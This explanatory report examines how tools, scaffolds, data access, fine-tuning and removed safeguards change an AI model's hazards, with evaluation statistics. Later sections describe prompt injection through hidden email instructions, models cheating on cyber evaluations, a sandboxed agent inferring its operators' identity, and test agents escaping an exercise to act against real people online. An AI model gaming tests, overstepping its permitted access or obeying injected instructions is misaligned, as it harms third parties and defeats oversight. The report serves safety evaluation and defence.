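# How tools, scaffolding, data access and fine-tuning change the hazards of an AI model after training

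## What can be added to a model after training

A post-training modification is any change made after an AI model's initial training that affects what the model can do. Someone may train the model further, give it tools, connect it to new data, remove its safeguards or build it into other software. Each of these can change the harm the model could do, so an earlier safety test can become out of date.

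The US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The two pose very different dangers, although they are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification programme for security work or for the life sciences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the whole difference between them to Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

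Many of those safeguards sit outside the model. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it described a set of classifiers: separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, say, an older and weaker model answers in Fable's place and the user gets a notice. By the company's early count this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. On a set of cyberattack tasks, though, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress at all. (Nobody was trying to get round the classifiers in that test, so it measures them under easy conditions.)

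The public release depended on these filters. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Fable and Mythos therefore have different hazard profiles. A model's hazard profile is the set of serious harms it could cause or enable, and how likely and severe each one is, given its abilities, tendencies, access, safeguards and users.

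### The model and the system around it

Models like Claude are neural networks, made of many layers of simple calculating units. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights, stored in a very large file, determine the model's output for a given input, and training is the process of setting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text, images or audio through the model while an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

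The second stage consists largely of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a trained model's weights. Developers may show the model chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images, or score its outputs and reward the good ones. They use fine-tuning to improve the model's skills and to shape its behavior. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from this stage. Other people can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights or if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

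Developers call the second stage "post-training", which is easily confused with "post-training modification", and the two share some techniques. For safety, the timing of a change matters more than the technique, because developers normally finish post-training before the release tests, while customers fine-tune the released model after them.

Most other additions leave the weights alone and turn the model into part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues use GPT-5 and ChatGPT to mark the distinction. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The components that matter most for hazards are these:

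- A tool is a program or device that the model can call and whose result comes back to it, such as a calculator, a web browser or a laboratory instrument.
- A scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop, supplies its tools and instructions and decides when to stop. A model with a scaffold and tools, able to take many steps towards a goal, is an agent.
- Retrieval means finding documents relevant to a request and placing them in the model's input. With it, a model whose training ended last year can answer from this morning's price list.
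- Inference compute is the computation spent running a model, as opposed to training it. An operator can spend more of it by having the model write out longer reasoning, or by running the model many times and keeping the best answer.

Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation when a model is used. Before that, most gains came from larger models and from more data and computation in initial training.

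### One harmless task, step by step

A weather lookup in Anthropic's developer documentation is about the simplest task that uses a tool, and a large agent follows the same steps.

In a sample that Anthropic provides, a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco, and the software sends the model the question along with a description of one tool. The description states the tool's name, its purpose, and the required input format, in this case a city and state. The model's weights hold no information about today's weather, so the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the weather tool and fills in "San Francisco, CA". According to Anthropic, the output also includes a signal that the model has stopped because it needs a tool.

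At this point nothing has happened outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software reads the request, runs the weather function and sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The model then uses the result to write its reply. In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, it replies that San Francisco is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy.

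An agent runs this process in a loop. If the user had asked for an email saying which of five cities was warmest, the software would have run five lookups and put each result into the model's input. The model would then have written a sixth request, to an email tool. The loop ends when the model writes an answer with no tool request in it, or when the software reaches a limit on steps or cost.

A model's request to look up a temperature and its request to delete a database are both a few lines of text. Their consequences depend on what the surrounding software will run and with what permissions. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Tools that a customer defines run in the customer's own application, where the customer decides what a request can access or change. The customer's programmers can also make the software ask a person before it acts.

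### A definition, and where the line falls

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, defined post-training modification broadly enough to cover everything described so far. The definition, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, was "modifying the capabilities of a covered model by any means". Covered models were the very large models to which the bill applied. The definition listed several means but was not limited to them. Some of those listed change the model's weights, others change what is around the weights, and two belong to both categories.

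| Item in the definition | Where the change happens |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | In the weights |
| Access to tools | Around the weights |
| Access to data | Around the weights if software places the data in the input; in the weights if someone trains the model on the data |
| Removing safeguards | Around the weights if the safeguard is a separate filter; in the weights if it is a trained habit of refusing |
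| Combining the model with other software | Around the weights |

Inference compute does not appear by name, but "by any means" covers it. (Tom Davidson and colleagues had already divided enhancements into five types in 2023, in order to measure them.)

The bill treated changes to a model's weights differently from changes to the tools, data and software around it. Until 2027, the main threshold for a covered model was training with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, 30% of that threshold, the result counted as a new covered model and that person as its developer. With less fine-tuning, it remained a "derivative" of the original. So did a copy with no fine-tuning, whatever tools, data or software someone added. The classification therefore depended on how much computation went into the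 weights, not on how much more dangerous the model had become. A good scaffold might help an attacker more than an expensive fine-tuning run on legal documents.

The phrase "modifying the capabilities" is also imprecise. Removing a filter from Fable changes what users can get out of the underlying model, but it does not make the model any better at finding software flaws.

### The parts of a hazard profile

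The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, groups the sources of serious risk under now-standard headings. A capability is what a model can do when it tries, under stated conditions. A propensity is what it tends to do, including whether it refuses harmful requests. An affordance is what its surroundings let it reach or act on, such as the internet, a computer or a laboratory instrument. The chapter groups affordances with "other systemic risk sources", which include the number of users and how easily someone could remove the guardrails or steal the model. This report treats safeguards and users as separate parts of the profile, because each can change while everything else stays the same.

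Take a software company that uses a model to check its own code for security flaws. At first its engineers paste code into a chat window and read the suggestions. Then:

- The company pays for more inference compute, so the model works on each file for an hour instead of a minute. It now finds flaws that it used to miss. Its capability, under these new conditions, has gone up.
- Someone fine-tunes the model so that it no longer refuses to write working attack code. It is no more skilled than before, but its propensity has changed.
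- An engineer connects it to a command line with network access. The attack code that used to appear on a screen can now reach a live machine, which is a change of affordance.
- An administrator switches off the filter that blocked requests about other companies' systems. The model and its connections are the same, with one safeguard fewer.
- The company opens the product to the public. Nothing technical has changed, but some of the new users want to break into things.

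The distinction between capabilities and affordances is less clear in practice. A command line lets the model run its own code, see the errors and correct them, so an engineer who adds one as an affordance has probably raised the model's capability as well. The Commission's chapter lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, and a tool makes a difference only when a model has both.

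Additions can also lower a hazard. The same company could require an engineer to approve every command that goes out over the network. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after the June launch and restored it by 1 July, with a new classifier on Fable. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards) that had prompted US export controls. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to stop blocking harmless questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it cut the blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the lifted blocks were false alarms, the hazard hardly rose, but that depends on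 how well Anthropic can tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

### One test, many configurations

A safety test examines a model in one configuration, meaning a particular combination of weights, safeguards, tools, scaffold and computing time. The result applies to that configuration and may not hold for another.

Published test scores already mix different configurations of a model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares Fable with other models on many tests, but the two cybersecurity scores are for Mythos, which got 76.3% on a set of simulated attack scenarios and 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws. Those scores indicate what the model underlying both versions can do with its safeguards loosened. They are a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable user would get, since the software sends many cybersecurity requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of scientific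 research tasks, the two versions score nearly the same, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos.

A test can also understate what the same weights could do with better tools or a better interface. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists attempt demanding biology tasks with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company says the teams ran into significant operational problems, which it attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. Someone could fix those problems without changing the weights, but it is hard to know whether the scores would then rise much, since the same passage also describes persistent failures of judgment in the model itself.

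How much an addition helps depends on the model, and a newer model may need less help with one task but gain more from help with another. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with harnesses that gave them many extra aids, while Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that supplied only the picture on the screen. But when Anthropic let models keep notes in files while playing another game, Slay the Spire, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved that of the older Opus 4.8. An evaluator who measured the benefit of note-keeping on Opus 4.8 would have underestimated it for Fable 5.

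Developers, their customers and criminals all build later configurations of a model. Anthropic planned a third version of Fable 5 for selected biologists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's customers attach tools and scaffolds that it has never tested. Underground marketplaces sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

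In the extreme case, someone steals the model's weights. Fable's classifiers are separate systems, so a stolen copy of the weights would not include them. Fable and Mythos also share one underlying model, so a thief who took one would have the other. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without stealing them. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring them.

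## Measuring how much an addition improves a model

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, so measuring the effect of an addition takes at least two tests. The evaluator changes one thing between them, such as access to a command line, and compares the scores. The model, tasks, scoring and computing budget stay the same.

Comparisons of a model with and without a scaffold can easily give the two sides different amounts of inference compute. A scaffold that makes eighty attempts at a problem will usually beat a single attempt without it, but eighty attempts without the scaffold might too. Unless both sides get the same amount of compute, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the scaffold or the extra compute.

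Some differences in how the two versions of a model are tested are legitimate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, requires identical scoring for every output but allows the prompts to differ. Instructions that suit a model without tools may not suit the same model with them. Evaluators should still put similar effort into both versions. If they spend a week tuning the version with tools and an hour on the version without, part of the measured gain comes from the extra tuning.

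Evaluators also have to tune on separate tasks from the final test, or the setup will fit those particular questions. The network's guide suggests using a handful of tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It calls tuning on the final tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds that researchers should fix a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot, and report both the additions that worked and those that failed.

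A tool can also raise a score without making the model any better at the task. A model with internet access may look up the answers to a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule), and one with access to a command line may delete the checks that its code fails. Evaluators have to read the logs to catch this.

### Is the gain real?

Suppose a model solves 60 of 200 programming tasks without a command line and 78 with one, a gain of nine percentage points. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different gain, and the evaluator needs to know how much the gain would vary between such sets of tasks.

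Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the two results task by task. Say the command line rescued 30 tasks that the model used to fail and spoiled 12 that it used to solve. Each rescued task counts as +1, each spoiled one as −1 and the other 158 as 0. The average of these differences is the gain, 0.09, and its standard error is

√(variance of the differences ÷ number of tasks)

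which here comes to about 3.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 3 to 15 points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and treats the two scores as coming from unrelated tests, the standard error rises to 4.7 points and the interval runs from just below zero to 18. The same data would then fail to show that the command line helped at all. Pairing works because some tasks are hard for the model with or without the addition, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty.

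Even the narrower interval is probably too optimistic. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred test items. Someone who began with 200 tasks and set most of them aside for tuning would have only 40 to 60 left. Related tasks can also make the interval too narrow, because ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Tests of agents often contain groups of similar tasks, so they have the same problem.

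Models also give different answers on different runs, and running each task several times reduces the resulting variance. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs could not cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to comparisons of three or more configurations. With only two, it gives the same answer as Miller's method.

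### Why separate gains do not add up

If the command line alone adds nine points and a second attempt at each task alone adds eight, the two together may add more or less than 17. If both mainly help with tasks the model failed because of a slip in its code, they will fix many of the same failures, and the total might be 11. The total could exceed 17 if, for example, the command line lets the model run its first answer and see what went wrong before trying again.

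To measure how two additions work together, an evaluator has to test four configurations: neither addition, each one alone, and both. Ten additions have 1,024 possible combinations. When Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed the field in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), few researchers had published results for additions both separately and together.

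One case in their survey is AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022 whose developers added six techniques one after another to a small model. Together the techniques raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. The first three added only 0.1 percentage points between them, while the fourth raised the rate from 6.8% to 10.6%. The sixth lowered it slightly, from 12.4% to 12.2%, but that change could be noise. The sequence also shows only what the sixth technique did after the other five, and it might have helped a good deal on its own.

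How much an addition helps also depends on the model. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often gain more than smaller ones. Similarly, the newer Fable 5 gained more from note-keeping than Opus 4.8.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Nine points on a programming test and nine points on a biology test may be very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit and chose training compute, because more of it tends to improve a model across the board. Their compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more training compute that would have given the same improvement as the addition. The calculation has four steps:

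1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the addition.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would produce a model reaching the higher score without the addition.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers ran no experiments and took the scores from other people's papers. Often they could only find a small model that, with an addition, beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a small language model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. There was no significant gain on translation, although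 one of the tools was a translator.

The survey sorts additions into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model, for instance by including solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution choice means generating several answers and picking one.
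- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning.

Removing a safeguard is not on the list, since the survey was about ability and not about willingness. These are some of its estimates:

| Addition | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
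| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Solution choice | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Data | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |

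Most of the additions had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The research group Epoch AI, which took part in the work, gave the main figure as 5 to 20 times more compute for under 1% of the cost in a summary with the same title. The AI Security Institute has repeated this range to explain why it works on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability before measuring it.

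These numbers are dated because they come from models released between 2020 and 2023, such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so telling a current model to think step by step would probably improve it much less. The low cost matters more today than the exact multiples, because people who could never afford to train a leading model can still improve one.

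### How far to trust the conversion

Step 3 is the weak point, because somebody has to estimate how scores rise with training compute. The simplest assumption is that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If an addition gains g points and a tenfold increase gains s points, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

The compute equivalent of the nine-point gain from the command line depends on how quickly benchmark scores rise with training compute. If scores rise 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to using 10^(9/15), or about 4, times the compute. If they rise only 3 points, it is equivalent to using 10^(9/3), or 1,000, times the compute. The model solves the same extra tasks in both cases, so the larger figure mostly reflects how little extra training helps on that benchmark.

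Sampling error adds further uncertainty, because the compute estimate grows exponentially with the measured gain. The interval of roughly 3 to 15 points converts to about 1.5 to 10 times the compute on the steeper slope, and to about 8 to more than 100,000 times on the shallower one.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that replacing an earlier agent with LATS improved results on a question-answering test as much as using about 400 times more training compute. LATS scored 39 points higher, and a tenfold increase in compute seemed to add 15 points. But they had only two models from which to estimate the 15 points, and they called the result very uncertain. On one mathematics benchmark, the same method gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times more training compute from combining fine-tuning with a majority vote over many answers. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high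 and blamed the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points.

Step-by-step reasoning is a good test because its value was estimated twice. The figure of over 9 came from PaLM models, some of which had too little training data for their size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the gain. With a newer family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the estimate of 0.05 was meaningless, because the larger of the two models happened to score below the smaller one, which made the slope negative. Taken literally, 0.05 would mean that asking for reasoning did as much damage as removing 95% of the training, but it raised the larger model's score on that dataset by more than ten points.

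The measure also fails where a model without additions scores zero. For example, a model without a browser cannot browse the web, however much extra training it gets. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several scaffolds. Such additions are often of most interest for safety because they let a model attempt something entirely new.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later measured compute-equivalent gains in controlled experiments. They studied improvements in training methods, not additions made after training, but two of their results call for caution when measuring either. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The gain from a single change also depended on the level of performance at which they measured it. Replacing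 an older network design with the modern one was equivalent to using about 8 times the compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one.

So the unit works for rough statements about many additions together, such as that cheap changes have sometimes matched a tenfold increase in training. For a single addition, it is more informative to report the gain in points, its confidence interval and any slope used to convert the gain into the unit.

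### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, directly measured the effect of additions on one family of models. Its researchers wanted to know how much more capable an agent might become if somebody made a modest further effort to improve it after a safety test.

They used four OpenAI models: GPT-4 after initial training only, GPT-4 as released in March 2023, the June 2023 update, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built four increasingly elaborate scaffolds around these models. The first let the model run commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's own chat format for calling tools. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a separate model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

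The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, two easy hacking challenges, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) per task, by which point extra tokens no longer helped.

With the basic scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's post-training and 30% with the June 2023 version, a gain of 26 points (the percentages are rounded). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold produced a similar gain. METR's scaffolds raised the rate from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so an addition can easily lower performance.

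METR's researchers took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has fine-tuned it competently to act as an agent. The evidence is thin because both 30% and 38% had a margin of error of about six points either way. If the two figures are treated as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, and where it falls in that range would matter a great deal to a safety assessor.

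The measurement was biased in both directions. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected agents of this strength to differ, which tends to exaggerate gains, and they spent only a day or two on getting the untuned GPT-4 to perform well. On the other hand, they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited service, left many obvious techniques untried, and used few tasks related to dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. They expected that substantial further gains were possible.

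### Forecasting later gains

Safety assessors want to know how much additions will improve a model over its whole life. SaferAI, a risk assessment organisation, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time, but got only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. It asked for experiments on how additions combine and for tests of dangerous abilities instead of averages over ordinary tasks.

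*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that such additions improve efficiency by a factor of three each year. That would be worth about seven points a year on a benchmark that rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, and less than one and a half on a benchmark that rises 3 points. Nearly all the additions behind the wider estimates date from 2022 and 2023, so there is little history to extrapolate from.

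Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted the scores of leading models from their release dates instead of from compute, using people's ratings of chatbot answers as an intermediate step. They made one forecast for models in a simple scaffold and another based on the best publicly reported results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Several factors may explain why this 29-point gap is so much larger than METR's eight points. The 62.2% was the best result from many teams' attempts, and the top scaffolds often used more inference compute and contained instructions written for that benchmark. METR tested its agents on tasks that nobody had used to build them.

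In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models would score 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones in January 2026. They expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% around March 2026 and the simple one to reach it in January 2028, so good scaffolding was worth nearly two years of progress in models. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the difference was only about six months. They thought this was because far fewer people had tried to raise scores there, which would mean that the gap partly measures how much work people have put in so far. Their forecast left out the recent growth in inference compute, and they warned that progress might be faster than they predicted.

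### From a higher score to greater harm

A better score on a biology benchmark means that the model answers more questions correctly. To do more harm with it, a novice must also ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well novices do this with an LLM's help.

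In one trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these, 76 were chosen at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence.

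Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Too few people succeeded to tell much about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Finer measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

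The same models did very well on biology benchmarks but helped people little in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a bad reply. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

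An addition could therefore raise a benchmark score without helping a user like this, while an interface that guided a beginner through each step might help the beginner a lot without changing the score. Hong and colleagues caution against applying their result to models with extra scaffolding and tools, or treating it as a worst case, and the models they tested are now well over a year old. A trial of an added tool would need another group of novices with both the model and the tool. At success rates this low, each group would need more than 300 people, by a standard sample-size formula, to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

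## Tool access

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had to do the laboratory work themselves, whatever advice they got from the models. An agent with tools can do some of the work itself. Tools may also let it do the work better than the model could without them, which is a separate effect and needs its own test.

### From a description to a result

Suppose a small company gives an agent one tool to read the company's inbox, one to look up customer records and one to send email. As with the weather tool, the model's only information about each tool is a short description in its input. If the description doesn't mention that the customer records start in 2020, the model will have no indication of this until a lookup for an older customer returns nothing.

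A customer emails to ask what she owes. The model requests her record using her customer number. Before running the request, the software checks that it has the right format and that this agent may use this tool. If the model had dropped a digit, the software would have returned an error message and the model could have corrected the number. Once it has the record, the model writes a request to the email tool containing the customer's address and a reply.

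By now the model's input is one long text containing the company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email, the record and any error messages. Labels mark where each part came from. The model follows those labels only because training has made that likely, so it could still act on instructions that a stranger wrote in the email.

Tools have three different effects in this example:

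- The lookup supplies an ability the model lacks. However well it reasons, a model cannot work out a stranger's unpaid invoices. A calculator does a similar job for a model that makes mistakes in long multiplications.
- The error message gives feedback, so the model can correct a slip before it spoils everything that follows.
- The email tool lets the model act on the world. Once the reply has gone out, nobody can call it back.

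A command line has all three effects, since a model can use it to run specialised programs, see what went wrong and change or delete files.

Giving a model the power to act may not change its test scores, although new abilities and feedback usually raise them. If the test is to write a convincing fraudulent email, the model gets the same score whether its email tool is a dummy or a working account, so an evaluator who looks only at scores will miss the difference.

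### Five steps, with and without feedback

Feedback can matter a great deal in a long task. Imagine a task with five steps, where an agent has a 60% chance of getting each step right and one wrong step ruins the result. With a single attempt at each step, the chance of finishing is

0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

Now give the agent a tool that shows after every step whether it worked, and allow up to three attempts per step. The agent gets stuck only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.4^3, or 6.4%. Its chance of getting through any one step rises to 93.6%, and its chance of finishing is

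0.936^5 ≈ 0.72, or 72%

The agent knows no more about the task than it did before, and extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. If the agent ran the whole task up to three times and learned only at the end of each run whether it had succeeded, it would succeed 22% of the time. It would also use more computation, averaging nearly 14 steps, compared with fewer than 8 with feedback at every step.

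All these figures assume independence, meaning that a failed attempt does not make the next attempt at the same step more likely to fail, and success at one step does not change the odds at another. Real agents often break the first condition, because a model that misunderstands a step will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose each step has a one-in-five chance of being beyond the model, and each attempt at any other step succeeds 75% of the time. The model's first attempt at a step still works 60% of the time, but with three attempts per step it finishes the task only 30% of the time, rather than 72%.

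Steps can also succeed or fail together. If a model that completes the first step always completes the rest, it finishes 60% of the time without retries, and multiplying the five success rates gives far too low an estimate.

The feedback may be poor. If the tool misses half of the failures, the agent carries on with wrong results when a failure goes unreported, and its chance of finishing falls from 72% to 23%. Some steps also allow only one real attempt. After one failed attempt to break into an account, the account may be locked or somebody may be watching it.

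### Comparisons with and without tools

The direct way to measure a tool's effect is to give one model the same tasks with and without it. Such comparisons are scarce in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. One reason is that a model without a command line cannot start on a simulated computer network, so it would score zero. Testers of dangerous abilities also tend to want the worst case, so they supply the tools from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match the tools a real attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

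In biology, a safety test from 2024 suggests that tools can matter a lot, though the result is now dated. Testers gave one of Anthropic's models bioinformatic tools, programs for analysing biological data. With them, the model matched and at times exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. This comparison measures the model and tools together, so working out how much the tools contributed would require the same model's score without them.

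In the clearest recent comparison, Anthropic's researchers connected language models to robots in several ways. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that had already learned to move the robot. Simple tools for finding their orientation also helped. Anthropic concluded that the models' capability depends heavily on the method of control, and that leading models still could not control a humanoid robot without a pretrained controller.

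Tools give a model more ways to cheat on a test, which complicates any comparison of its scores with and without them. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some of the gain from tools on such tests may therefore come from shortcuts that wouldn't work against a real target, although a model that is good at finding shortcuts is dangerous in its own way.

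### Instructions hidden in untrusted text

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a stranger could email a company's AI agent an ordinary question about an invoice, with an extra line in white text on a white background telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it already has access to the records and a way to send them.

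The software ran a lookup and sent an email without the attacker breaking into anything. The agent had permission to do both, so a permissions check would show nothing wrong.

Theft of this kind requires an agent that reads untrusted text, holds private data and can send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three closes this route but also limits what the agent can do. It cannot answer customers' emails without reading them, or tell customers what they owe without access to the records. The company could have the agent save its replies as drafts for an employee to send. This is probably the least disruptive fix, but it depends on the employee reading each draft, which is less likely when there are two hundred a day.

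Developers can also train models to ignore hidden instructions, but attackers can overcome a low failure rate by trying many times. If one malicious email in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 2,000 different ones has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^2000). Limiting what the agent can reach reduces the harm an attack can do even when the model is fooled.

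Some tools can send messages without this being obvious. For example, an agent can put information in the requests that a tool sends to fetch web pages. An agent may also find private information that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026 AISI described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

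Other harms do not require the full combination. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can run commands could delete files or install malicious software without access to private data.

### AISI's cyber evaluation

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to use prompt injection against other people's AI systems during a test by AISI. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download the software they needed, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

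In 10 of the runs, agents left the exercise and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent running Mythos 5.

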